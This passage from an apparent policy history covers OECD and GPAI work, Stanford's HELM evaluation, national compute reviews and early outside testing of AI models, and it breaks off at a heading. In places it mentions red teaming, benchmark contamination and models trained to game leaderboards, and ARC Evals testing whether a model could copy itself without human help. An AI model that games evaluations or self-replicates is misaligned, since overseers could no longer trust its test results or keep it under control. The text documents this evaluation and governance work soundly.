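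The OECD (2024) announced the merger in New Delhi in July 2024. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name and began with 44 countries. The ministers' declaration from the same meeting acknowledged the risks of advanced AI, including malicious use, but the merger plan did not set up a laboratory to test for them. Ministers met again in New Delhi in early 2026, during India's AI Impact Summit.

### Why none of them tested a frontier model

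The most obvious reason these bodies did not test AI models is that nobody had asked them to. AI Watch probably came closest to having the skills, since four of the people who wrote the readiness report worked at the JRC, but its instructions excluded testing. The OECD's task was to help governments compare policies. GPAI's four groups covered subjects that experts could write useful reports on without working with a model.

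Even with a different mandate, the three bodies would have had trouble getting access to AI models. OpenAI decided who could use GPT-3, and none of them could legally overrule it. The United States belonged to both the OECD and GPAI, so in practice neither was likely to demand more from American companies without American agreement. Under the GPAI merger plan, the partnership makes decisions by consensus, so a single objection can block one.

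Staffing and pace would also have been obstacles. Many of the experts had jobs in universities, companies and national governments, an arrangement better suited to writing a year-long report than to running a laboratory that must be ready whenever a company finishes a model. The merged partnership's main decision-making body meets at least twice a year, and delegates receive documents three weeks in advance. In 2025, outside testers had one week with two Anthropic models, less time than delegates get to read documents before a meeting.

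It would be unfair to single these bodies out for not routinely testing frontier models before 2023. National governments had more money and clearer legal powers, and they did not do so either.

### What shared definitions and wide membership offer

The OECD's definition of an AI system covers machines that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. It gives countries a common starting point for measuring AI use. If one country counted every spam filter as an AI system and another counted only chatbots, the first would appear to use far more AI, and their totals would not be comparable however carefully they counted. The EU's AI Act uses a very similar definition. Work of this kind is useful because many governments accept the result, though getting them to accept it is part of why the work is slow.

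The merger plan gives all members equal standing, including countries outside the OECD such as India, which chaired GPAI in 2024, and Serbia, which was due to chair it next. Their membership matters because a testing team in London or Washington may learn a great deal about a new model without learning how schools in Serbia use it. China, the home of many leading AI developers, belonged to neither body at the time of the merger, which left a large gap in coverage.

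### The incidents monitor

The OECD's best-known later project is its AI incidents monitor, which counts cases of harm and entered its first phase in 2023. In May 2024 the OECD published definitions for it. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. When the symptom chatbot recommends a lethal dose, the event is an incident if the patient takes it and a hazard if a pharmacist notices the mistake in time.

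The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor classifies events reported in the news. A commercial service groups news articles about the same event and picks out those that concern AI. A small OpenAI model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the event is already in the database.

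The system examines about 1,000 events a day and keeps around 10, though the same page elsewhere gives 30. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, from 2025, put the average at about 330 a month, which fits the lower figure. Because so few events belong in the database, even a low error rate can make a large share of its entries false. If 10 of the 1,000 were genuine and the models found them all, but also wrongly kept 1 in 200 of the others, about 5 of the day's 15 entries would be false.

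A larger difficulty is that the monitor counts only incidents reported in the news. A chatbot's bad advice to a patient at home may never be reported, whereas a celebrity deepfake almost certainly will be. The system also collects articles for only four days after an event, so a later story can appear as a separate incident. In September 2026 the OECD still labelled the monitor a beta version, with sources in Arabic, English, French and German. It noted that incidents were getting more attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share could mean that AI was doing less harm relative to how much people used it, or only that newspapers were printing more stories about other AI topics, such as companies' share prices.

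The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks which themes are gaining or losing coverage. This is reasonable evidence of what journalists are noticing. The OECD plans to add direct submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would cover some of the cases journalists miss.

In February 2025 the OECD also launched a voluntary reporting framework under which AI developers describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI. The OECD's first analysis covered reports from 20 organisations, and by November 2026 it was analysing submissions to a second version of the framework. It relies on the developers' own accounts and does not test their models.

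### The capability indicators

In June 2025 the OECD revisited the question AI Watch had tried to answer, and compared AI with people. Its AI Capability Indicators, which more than 50 experts helped develop over five years, cover nine human abilities. Three concern the physical world (seeing, handling objects and controlling a robot). The other six are using language, dealing with people, solving problems, being creative, learning and remembering, and thinking critically, including about one's own thinking. Each ability has a five-level scale, with the capabilities that are hardest for AI at the top. Each level has a short description of what a system at that level can do accurately and consistently.

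The aim was to make test results understandable to people outside the field. An education minister can do little with a benchmark score of 88 per cent, and the OECD points out that even AI researchers are unsure how such scores relate to real tasks. A description of what AI can reliably do with language is easier to compare with what a school teaches. But good tests for the higher levels often do not exist, so the scales are least certain at the levels where the most capable models would be placed. The experts also drafted an indicator for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta version and published in a technical report.

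Like AI Watch, the indicators depend on public evidence, so they cannot reflect models that companies keep private. They also took five years to develop, which is a long time in this field. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* set two priorities for 2026, keeping the ratings up to date and linking them to the tasks people do at work. It also asked outsiders to send in benchmarks and evaluations. In April 2026 the OECD scheduled a conference session, *AI's Implications for work* (2026), to introduce a database that applies the indicators to occupations and present its first findings.

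## University evaluations of foundation models, 2021 and 2022

The OECD and AI Watch collected published evidence about AI rather than running language models themselves. At Stanford, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran the same tests on 30 language models and reported the results in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). The project grew out of an argument for outside scrutiny that some of the same researchers had made a year earlier.

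### Stanford's case for outside scrutiny

Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than 100, gave foundation models their name in an August 2021 report. They observed that companies did almost all the research on building these models, and doubted that commercial incentives would be enough to protect the public. Drug companies spend little on malaria treatments because the patients cannot afford them. By the same reasoning, AI companies would neglect products for poor people and ignore harms to others, such as lost jobs. Universities exist partly to produce public knowledge, and they employ lawyers, ethicists and social scientists as well as computer scientists.

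But universities were losing access to the technology. Academics could still learn a good deal from small models, since larger models often differ only in being more accurate. They could not use small models to study abilities that appear only at large scale, such as GPT-3's ability to perform a task from a description. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that governments pay for shared computing, as they had paid for the Hubble Space Telescope.

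The Stanford proposal also called for outsiders to audit models before full release. OpenAI had set a partial precedent in 2019, when it released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and held back the full version, with 1.5 billion, until later that year. The delay gave people time to test the model, though they found only some of its capabilities and limitations. Auditors would work during a similar staged release, with access to the training data and the model's gradients, which show how changing each weight would change the result.

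Bommasani and colleagues proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, decide who got early access. They worried that a developer choosing its own testers could favour friendly ones, and that testers might withhold unflattering results for fear of losing access. This proposal for independent pre-deployment testing came two years before the AI safety institutes, but it took up only a few sentences and included no budget, legal powers or plan for responding to a bad result.

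Jack Clark and Whittlestone's monitoring plan came out that August. Clark also spoke that month at Stanford's workshop on foundation models, according to the agenda published by the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The people making these proposals were therefore in contact, but this does not show that either plan influenced the other.

### BIG-bench and the EleutherAI harness

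BIG-bench, which Srivastava and colleagues released in 2022, pooled more than 200 tasks written by several hundred researchers. Liang and colleagues describe it as a collection of datasets, each with a standard way of posing the task and usually with accuracy as the only measure. Inviting so many contributors brought in tasks that one team would not have thought of, but the collection covers only what people chose to submit. A health ministry could see which medical questions were included but would find no list of the medical uses left out.

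EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, worked on making tests consistent. Its free software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, lets anyone run almost any benchmark on any model. Users choose the tests, and the software supplies a default method for each one. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* how much the method can affect a score. EleutherAI's own model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4 per cent on a set of mostly four-choice science questions in one format and 26.5 per cent in another, which is close to guessing. The model could often identify the right answer, but not in the second format. Two laboratories could therefore accurately report very different scores for the same model on the same questions.

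### How HELM fills in its grid

Liang and colleagues started by listing what people might want to know about a language model, and only then chose the tests. The result is a grid. Each row is a scenario, meaning a task on a particular kind of text in a particular language, such as summarising English news articles. Each column is something to measure:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model is right, or the nearest equivalent for the task |
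| Calibration | Whether the probabilities it gives its answers match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the wording changes, for instance through typing errors |
| Fairness | Accuracy when the dialect changes, or the race or gender of the people mentioned |
| Bias | How unevenly its writing mentions different groups or links them to occupations |
| Toxicity | How much of its writing an automatic filter rates as abusive |
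| Efficiency | The time and resources it uses |

With 16 core scenarios and seven measures, the grid has 112 cells, and the researchers filled 98 of them. Most of the other 14 combinations make no sense. For example, a model that only picks an answer to a multiple-choice question writes nothing that could be abusive. Another 26 scenarios cover narrower subjects, including reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted books.

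The 30 models came from 12 developers. Before HELM, researchers had tested each model on an average of 17.9 per cent of the core scenarios, or about three of the 16, and often under different conditions. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic had no tests in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0 per cent. Every model got the same instructions and the same worked examples, normally five, and the researchers ran each test with three different sets of examples.

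### One cell: GLM-130B and film reviews

GLM-130B is a 130-billion-weight model from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In one scenario, it had to label film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. Liang and colleagues used up to 1,000 test items per scenario.

GLM-130B labelled 95.5 per cent of the reviews correctly, the highest accuracy of any model. If it saw 1,000 reviews, the 95 per cent margin of error is:

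- 1.96 × √(0.955 × 0.045 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.013

GPT-NeoX-20B came second with 94.8 per cent, so the order of the top two could easily be chance.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the predictions by the probability the model had given its own answer and divided them into ten groups of equal size:

- calibration error = the average, over the ten groups, of the gap between the mean probability and the share of correct answers

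If the model gave 100 reviews an average probability of 70 per cent and labelled 90 of them correctly, the gap for that group would be 0.20. GLM-130B's overall calibration error was 0.18. Overconfidence can explain at most 0.045 of this, because the average probability in any group can exceed the share of correct answers by no more than the share of wrong ones, and the model was wrong on only 4.5 per cent of all reviews. At least 0.135 must therefore come from giving correct answers too low a probability. A company that had staff recheck every label with a probability below 80 per cent might pay for a lot of unnecessary work.

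The researchers measured robustness in two ways. First, a program made small changes that kept a review's meaning, such as common misspellings, and the model got credit only if it labelled every version correctly. GLM-130B's score fell by only 1.7 percentage points. Second, people edited reviews to reverse the verdict. Such an edit would turn "I was sorry when it ended" into "I was relieved when it ended". Accuracy fell from 95.6 to 86.9 per cent, so the share of errors roughly tripled. A model that misses such a change is probably relying on something other than the reviewer's opinion.

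The second method found much more, but it needs people to write the edits, and suitable sets existed for only two of the 16 core scenarios.

### What the 30 models showed

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model, winning more than 90 per cent of its head-to-head comparisons. A Microsoft and NVIDIA model with 530 billion weights came second, and Anthropic's, with 52 billion, came third. OpenAI and Anthropic had given their models extra training to follow instructions, which probably explains why Anthropic's came so close to a model ten times its size. Larger models were reliably more accurate than smaller ones from the same family, but size was a poor guide to accuracy across developers. This matters for Whittlestone and Clark's idea of using compute as an early warning, because ranking these models by size alone would have put them in badly the wrong order.

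Models that were more accurate were usually also more robust and fairer, but there were serious exceptions. On questions about stories, the Microsoft and NVIDIA model's score fell from 72.6 to 38.9 per cent when the researchers introduced small changes such as typing errors. Most models were also poor at spotting abusive comments, and Meta's OPT-175B, one of the better models overall, did no better than chance at this task.

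On a test of social bias, text-davinci-002 answered 89.5 per cent of the questions correctly, far more than any other model. But when a question did not give enough information to answer it, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers leaned towards common social prejudices. A government that chose the most accurate model on this test would therefore have chosen one that showed this bias.

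### What it cost, and who had to agree

The whole evaluation took 4,939 runs and about 17.4 million queries. The commercial APIs cost $38,001 at list prices, which the developers covered with free credits. Running the downloadable models took about 19,500 graphics-processor hours, or more than three months on eight processors. The time of the paper's 50 authors probably cost more, but a government could have afforded all of it.

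Money was less useful for getting access to the models. Anyone could download 10 of them, and 17 were available through restricted APIs. The other three were closed, and the researchers could test them only because Anthropic and Microsoft agreed. The researchers thanked Clark and other Anthropic staff for their help. Google contributed funding, but the researchers could not include its PaLM and LaMDA models because they could not get access to them.

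Liang and colleagues acknowledged relying on their centre's relationships with developers. A less well-connected university might not have got as far. They designed HELM for black-box access because that was what researchers could usually get, although their colleagues' 2021 report had asked for gradients and training data.

### HELM as a model for a public body

Stanford HAI presented the framework in a February 2023 policy brief, *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models*, to bring it to governments' attention. HELM is closest to the statistical office that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind, because it measures many products in the same way and publishes the figures. Liang and colleagues also released every prompt and every model's replies, so anyone who doubts a score can read the answers behind it, whereas NIST kept its face photographs secret. Liang and colleagues also published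 a long list of what they had left out, including medical and financial text and every language except English.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) does not combine its grid of results into a single score, because one model is rarely better than another on everything. A clinic may care most about calibration, and the maker of a phone app about speed. The paper accepts that single figures such as GDP are useful despite their flaws, but says that no weighting would suit everyone. A statistical office can let its readers weight the results, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release would have to choose the weights itself, and HELM has no pass mark.

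Even identical conditions can be unfair. There are several ways to give a model a multiple-choice question. The tester can list all the answers together, as in an exam, or present each answer separately and see which one the model finds most probable. The tester can also correct for answers that are simply common phrases. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the choice decided which of two models looked better:

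| Method | OPT-175B | Anthropic's 52-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers presented separately, with the correction | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Answers presented separately | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Answers listed together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

If a public body required the first method, it would report a near tie, with OPT slightly ahead. If it required the third, it would report that Anthropic's model was more than twice as accurate as OPT. If it let developers choose, each would pick the method that gave its own model the best score. Testing with several methods and publishing the range of scores would be fairer but would cost more. Liang and colleagues left commercial models out of their study of prompts because of the expense.

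Because HELM is open, outsiders can easily check its results, but developers can also easily cheat by training models on the test questions. Most developers disclosed too little about their training data for HELM's researchers to know whether it contained those questions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models that researchers deliberately trained on the test questions of HELM-lite, a version with ten scenarios that costs less to run. Biderman and colleagues report a subtler method: people fine-tuned models to suit the formatting of a popular public leaderboard without making them more capable. Sealed test data, as in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, would prevent this, but outsiders would then have to trust questions they cannot see.

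Tests also become less useful as models genuinely improve. In 2022, nine models already scored around 95 per cent on the film reviews, which made them hard to tell apart. The best score in HELM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 52.1 per cent. HELM-lite still included those problems, but they are far too easy for the leading models of 2026. Liang and colleagues had meant HELM to be a "living benchmark" that people would keep updating, so a public body copying it would need a permanent budget for new questions.

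Harder questions take longer to write, so newer tests are often smaller and their scores less certain. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems, so a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Yet Biderman and colleagues note that developers often boast of small gains on such tests.

Some of the models could also have changed during the evaluation, because companies can update a model behind an API without telling its users. Liang and colleagues recorded when they sent each query, but they had no way to check for changes and assumed that the models stayed the same. Once a company withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. A public body with legal powers could require developers to keep a fixed copy of each version the body tests.

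HELM's largest gap was in testing for severe misuse. It examined disinformation and found that the largest models could write realistic headlines in support of a given claim. It had no tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the researchers listed spam and fraud among its omissions. They also left out attacks in which someone keeps adjusting a prompt until the model fails, because these take too many queries to run on 30 models. The robustness scores therefore measure how well models handle careless typing rather than deliberate attacks. Six months after HELM, Shevlane and colleagues took up evaluations for the most serious harms.

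### Legal protection for outside testers

Most companies' terms of service were another obstacle for a university that wanted to fill this gap, because they forbid asking a chatbot how to make a weapon, even to test whether it will answer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Researchers also feared lawsuits. Some responded by choosing milder subjects or sharing their findings only with close colleagues, so the rules discouraged the most important tests. The paper's 23 authors included Liang, Bommasani and someone from EleutherAI.

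They asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Both had a precedent in computer security, where the US Department of Justice issued guidance in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith researchers.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies let trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide who qualifies, or at least give suspended researchers a proper appeal. The first option resembles the staged release board of 2021, because both would have someone other than the developer choose the testers. It would also help with favouritism, as researchers had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programme.

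These promises would be voluntary, however, and would not give anyone deeper access to a model. They would also cover only products already on the market, so a developer could still keep independent researchers away until release.

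## National compute reviews and public access to large models, 2021 to 2023

Researchers without access to a company's model can try to train their own, but by 2022 very few universities had the computing power to do so at the largest scale. Several governments considered supplying that power. An American task force, a British review panel and an OECD expert group all published their findings in early 2023, focusing mainly on research and economic growth. A small group of researchers, several of whom wrote to or worked with more than one of these bodies, wanted governments to use compute for oversight as well, because training a very powerful model takes so many chips that whoever supplies them can find out who is training it.

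### The compute divide

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group in Oxford, sent evidence to both the American and the British reviews. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, reported that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2012, and that private laboratories had trained every model that set a new compute record since 2016. Both findings came from a study by Jaime Sevilla and others.

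Better hardware explains only a small part of the growth in training compute. According to Heim and Anderljung's evidence to the British review, it grew by a factor of 55 million in 12 years, while the fastest supercomputer became only 245 times faster. The computing power of graphics chips per dollar doubled only every two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying or renting specialised chips in larger numbers and running them for longer. Google trained its language model PaLM for more than 64 days on thousands of chips, which would have cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million at cloud prices.

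Studying a finished model is much cheaper than training one. Heim and Anderljung estimated that the computing for one study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 cost less than $100, and perhaps only $24. But the study was possible only because OpenAI gave people access to GPT-3. Anyone could download BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, but running it takes more than 350 gigabytes of memory, and a suitable server cost over $199,000 at launch. A government could therefore help researchers by buying chips or by arranging access to existing models, but the official plans concentrated on chips.

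### The American task force

Congress asked NIST for a risk management framework and, in the same Act, set up a task force to plan a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Its 12 members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations, and included people from NIST and Google. They started work in June 2021.

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a single website through which American researchers, students, non-profits and small businesses could use computers, data and software from many suppliers. The service would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would buy computing and other resources in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart, so that the equipment would not all become outdated at once. An independent organisation would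 run the service for $55 million to $65 million a year.

The task force listed auditing, testing and evaluation, and AI safety among the fields that would benefit. But researchers would have to choose to work on them, and the plan assigned no one to test companies' models for the government. An ethics board would help write rules for screening research proposals for threats to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Heim and Anderljung had told the task force in 2022 that its draft protected sensitive data well but did too little to address the dangers of models that people might train with public computers.

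### The British review

Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice president of research at Google, led the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). The panel reported in March that Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's computing capacity and that its most powerful public machine ranked 28th. Researchers could use fewer than 1,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, then a standard choice for training large models. A public supercomputer in Italy had about 14,000, and Meta had used 21,400 in 2022.

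The panel recommended setting up an AI Research Resource by that summer, with at least 3,000 top-specification AI chips. The resource was meant to give every British AI researcher enough compute for small experiments and leave room for large training runs. *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*, by the technology trade body techUK, reports that the review came with a £900 million commitment to AI computing and a much larger general-purpose supercomputer.

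In its one paragraph on oversight, the panel suggested that the government might consider how AI research with both civilian and harmful uses is checked for safety, and might support research into ways to monitor how people use compute. Elsewhere it mentioned that companies could share their models securely with selected users through public facilities. The panel included none of these ideas in its ten recommendations.

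### The OECD's attempt to count compute

Governments making plans like these did not know how much AI compute their countries had. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) set out three questions for each government: how much compute the country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries. In a survey for the project, 27 per cent of the 118 respondents said they measured their AI compute capacity, and 31 per cent said they did not. The rest measured it irregularly or did not know.

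A country's AI computing capacity is hard to count. A data centre may run weather forecasts in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. If a French company rents chips in Ireland from an American firm, it is unclear which country should count them. The best-known ranking, the Top500 list of supercomputers, relies on voluntary entries and does not separate AI from other work. Countries also rank differently depending on whether the measure is the number of machines or their total speed. In November 2022, China had 32 per cent of the machines on the list and 11 per cent of the total speed, while the United States had 25 per cent of the machines and 44 per cent of the speed.

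The British panel also used the Top500, so its figure of 1.3 per cent probably reflects Britain's scientific supercomputers better than its AI chips. The count of A100s was more relevant to AI.

The OECD's exercise resembles the monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark had proposed in 2021, and Clark was one of the expert group's three chairs. Another chair came from NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and stood to gain if governments decided they needed more. The blueprint mainly covered national capacity, so an official who followed it might learn that a country had 50,000 AI chips without learning that one company was using 20,000 of them to train a single model. A later OECD working paper, described by The Living Library, offers a way to estimate how much AI compute cloud companies rent out and where it is located.

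### What 3,000 chips could train

The British review did not say which chips the government should buy. Suppose it bought 3,000 A100s. Each can perform up to 312 trillion calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that:

- 3,000 × 312 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second
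- 3.7 × 10¹⁷ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10²² calculations a day

Dividing the compute that each model needed by the daily total gives the length of the training run:

| Model | Calculations to train it | Time on 3,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | About 10 days |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | About 77 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (an outside estimate) | About 650 days, or nearly two years |

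Two projects suggest that the first row is about right. French researchers trained BLOOM on 384 A100s for four months, and the GLM-130B team used 768 for just over two months. Both models are similar in size to GPT-3 or somewhat smaller, and 3,000 chips could do the same work as either project in roughly 15 days.

These times assume that one project has the whole machine and that nothing goes wrong. With a quarter of the chips, a PaLM-sized run would take about ten months. Developers also need compute for trial runs before the final one. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, a machine that could match the record run in 77 days one year would take 308 days to match the new record a year later.

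A public body with this machine could still learn things it could not learn through an API. It could train two GPT-3-sized models, one with biology papers in its training data and one without, and compare how well they answered questions about viruses. Training both would take about 20 days. Because the researchers had chosen the data and owned the weights, they could look inside the models for the cause of any difference. They could also test downloadable models quickly. Stanford's HELM tests of the open models would take about six and a half hours on 3,000 chips of similar speed.

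Public computing power alone would not be enough to find out what GPT-4 could do. Training a copy would take too long, and a smaller model could lack some of GPT-4's abilities as well as OpenAI's fine-tuning and safeguards. A government worried about a model that a company was about to release would need access to that model, however many public chips were available.

### Access to models, with conditions on compute

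Heim and Anderljung had seen this problem in 2022 and proposed that the American resource run a platform where researchers could use large models over an API. Researchers could spend their public compute allowance there, even if a company was running the model on its own machines. The platform would let them fine-tune models and, to some extent, study their inner workings, which ordinary customers can rarely do.

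GovAI expected that persuading companies to take part would be the hardest step. Some might join for their reputation or to have outsiders find faults in their models, and the government could pay others. The platform could start with models from universities, which had less to lose by sharing. GovAI thought outside scrutiny was especially valuable for government models that affected people's lives, such as software that flags suspected tax fraud, and access to these models could be compulsory.

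Heim and Anderljung also wanted stricter conditions for people who used more public compute. A student with a small project would describe it, sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks. A team training a large general-purpose model would follow NIST's risk management framework and go through a longer review. It might also have to undergo an outside audit or a red-team exercise, or give a few dozen researchers early access to the model and pay them for any flaws they found. The government could in effect require pre-deployment testing as a condition of a public grant, without a new law. But OpenAI and Google did not need public chips, so the rule would not apply to the developers of the most powerful models.

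Whittlestone and colleagues, two of them from Anthropic, submitted evidence to the British review in 2022. They asked for more compute for universities, especially for safety research. They also asked the government to monitor how AI developers in general used compute, not only on public computers, and to monitor larger users more closely.

### The "missed opportunity" reply

The British panel took up the request for university compute but not the request for monitoring. Five researchers published a reply, speaking for themselves and not their employers. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called it a missed opportunity and made four proposals:

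1. People who wanted large amounts of compute from the new resource would have to show that they would use it responsibly or submit their systems to outside review.
2. AI companies would report training runs above a very high threshold to the government, and might later need a licence for them. A voluntary pilot could come first.
3. Companies that sell computing power would check who their largest AI customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering.
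4. The research resource would give academics API access to companies' most advanced models as well as chips.

The second and third proposals would have reached private developers. Suppose a start-up rents 10,000 A100s from a cloud company for 90 days. At 40 per cent efficiency, they could perform about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, nearly four times as many as PaLM's training required. The cloud company can work this out from its own bill, without looking at the customer's data, but it would have to ask whether the start-up is training one huge model or running a thousand small experiments.

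A customer could avoid attention by splitting the work between suppliers, although training one model across distant data centres is difficult. Companies with their own data centres are a bigger gap in the customer checks. Google, for example, is both a leading AI developer and a cloud company, so it would have to investigate itself. The reporting rule would cover such companies, and the customer checks could help to catch others that failed to report.

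Officials would learn only that a large model was coming and roughly how large it was, even if the report was honest. Someone would still have to test the model, and the reply did not propose a government team for this. Its closest proposal was API access for academics, who would choose their own questions and might not get access before release.

One of the five researchers worked at OpenAI, and the reply quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in support of government insight into very large training runs. So the idea had some industry support, at least while it was still vague.

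### Is compute a good thing to measure?

Compute is the easiest of the main ingredients of an AI model for a government to track. Whittlestone and colleagues pointed out that data, algorithms and skilled people are hard to count, whereas computing power is easy to quantify, hard to duplicate and concentrated in few hands. Officials can also estimate the compute for a model before training begins, when there is nothing yet to test. Several of the same researchers later made the case at much greater length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

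Like Whittlestone and Clark, Heim and Anderljung treated compute as a sign of a model's potential for good and harm. This is the weak point in their argument, because compute is an unreliable sign for any single model, as HELM's results on model size had suggested. They cited a drug-discovery model that scientists had repurposed to search for poisons as evidence that a model's intended purpose is not a safe guide to its risks. It suggested molecules that the scientists predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. This example also counts against a single compute threshold, since specialised scientific models can need far less compute than language models. Heim and Anderljung therefore recommended different thresholds for different fields.

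A second difficulty is that better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute. The OECD cites researchers who trained neural networks up to seven times faster by improving the algorithms. If a government set a reporting threshold at 10²⁵ calculations and developers then achieved the same sevenfold gain on large language models, a model that previously needed 10²⁵ calculations would need only about 1.4 × 10²⁴, and its developer would not have to report it.

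Whittlestone and colleagues expected their rules to burden only a handful of companies, which was reasonable in 2023. But chips get cheaper. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $16 million today will cost $1 million in ten years, and a fixed threshold will start to apply to universities and small firms. That is a reason to raise the threshold over time, although more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Governments will therefore need to revise any threshold regularly, and they will need evidence from tests to decide whether to raise or lower it.

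*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. It recommends using a compute threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look, then deciding what safety measures they need through model evaluations and risk assessments. This seems the right role for a threshold, and a more modest one than licensing models by size. It also makes the policy depend on someone being able to carry out the evaluations.

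### What governments built

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, opened a pilot version of the NAIRR in January 2024. The task force had suggested a pilot so that researchers would have something to use while the full resource was being planned. Federal agencies and companies contributed computing, data and software. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that offered access to their models. This was close to what Heim and Anderljung had proposed, but the companies set the terms. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre.

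Britain missed its target of summer 2023. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) describes two new supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, as the first phase of the AI Research Resource. By July 2025 researchers had been using many of the new chips for about six months under an early-access scheme. The resource's stated capacity was 21 "AI exaFLOPS", or 21 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. On paper that is about 22 times the top speed of 3,000 A100s, but manufacturers usually quote such figures for less precise arithmetic, so the real advantage in training is smaller.

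The roadmap guarantees a share of this capacity to Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) for testing foundation models, red teaming and studying the risks of the most advanced systems. The 2023 review, written before the institute existed, had planned the resource for academic and commercial researchers. For everyone else, the roadmap lists five principles for deciding who gets compute, such as backing national priorities and moving fast. None concerns the risks of the model a user wants to train, so the idea of stricter checks for larger users is not among the main rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute has since recommended that governments explore attaching conditions to the use of public compute.

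In April 2026 the published plan was still to expand the resource twentyfold, to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. According to the same document, demand for compute at the frontier of AI will grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade.

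## Company red teaming and the first outside evaluators, 2022 to March 2023

In 2022, governments could buy chips for researchers, but developers still decided who could test the largest models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outsiders to attack their models. ARC Evals, a small non-profit, also got early access and tested whether a model could earn money and copy itself without human help.

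### Why developers could not rely on forecasts

In February 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Jack Clark and other Anthropic staff, argued that particular abilities are much harder to forecast than the average error that scaling laws describe. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. The researchers compared this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. A dangerous ability could appear as suddenly as addition did, so a forecast cannot replace testing each new model.

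Part of the jump may come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has three digits, counts as right only if all three are right, and the model gets each digit right with the same independent probability:

- 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 ≈ 0.8 per cent of answers right
- 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43 ≈ 8 per cent
- 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 80 per cent

A developer that scored each digit of an answer separately might have seen the ability coming. But someone has to choose the right component to measure in advance, which is difficult when nobody expects the ability. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could steer it to any subject, so a product designed for one purpose gave them access to the model's full range of abilities.

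The paper recommended that developers red team their own models and publish their methods. It also suggested prizes for people who find repeatable ways to break a system, and a commercial market for red teaming. Under its proposals, governments would pay for academic computing, support audits, and measure and monitor AI systems in use, as Whittlestone and Clark had proposed six months earlier. It mentioned regulation only in general terms and left testing before release mainly to the developers.

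### Anthropic's 324 red teamers

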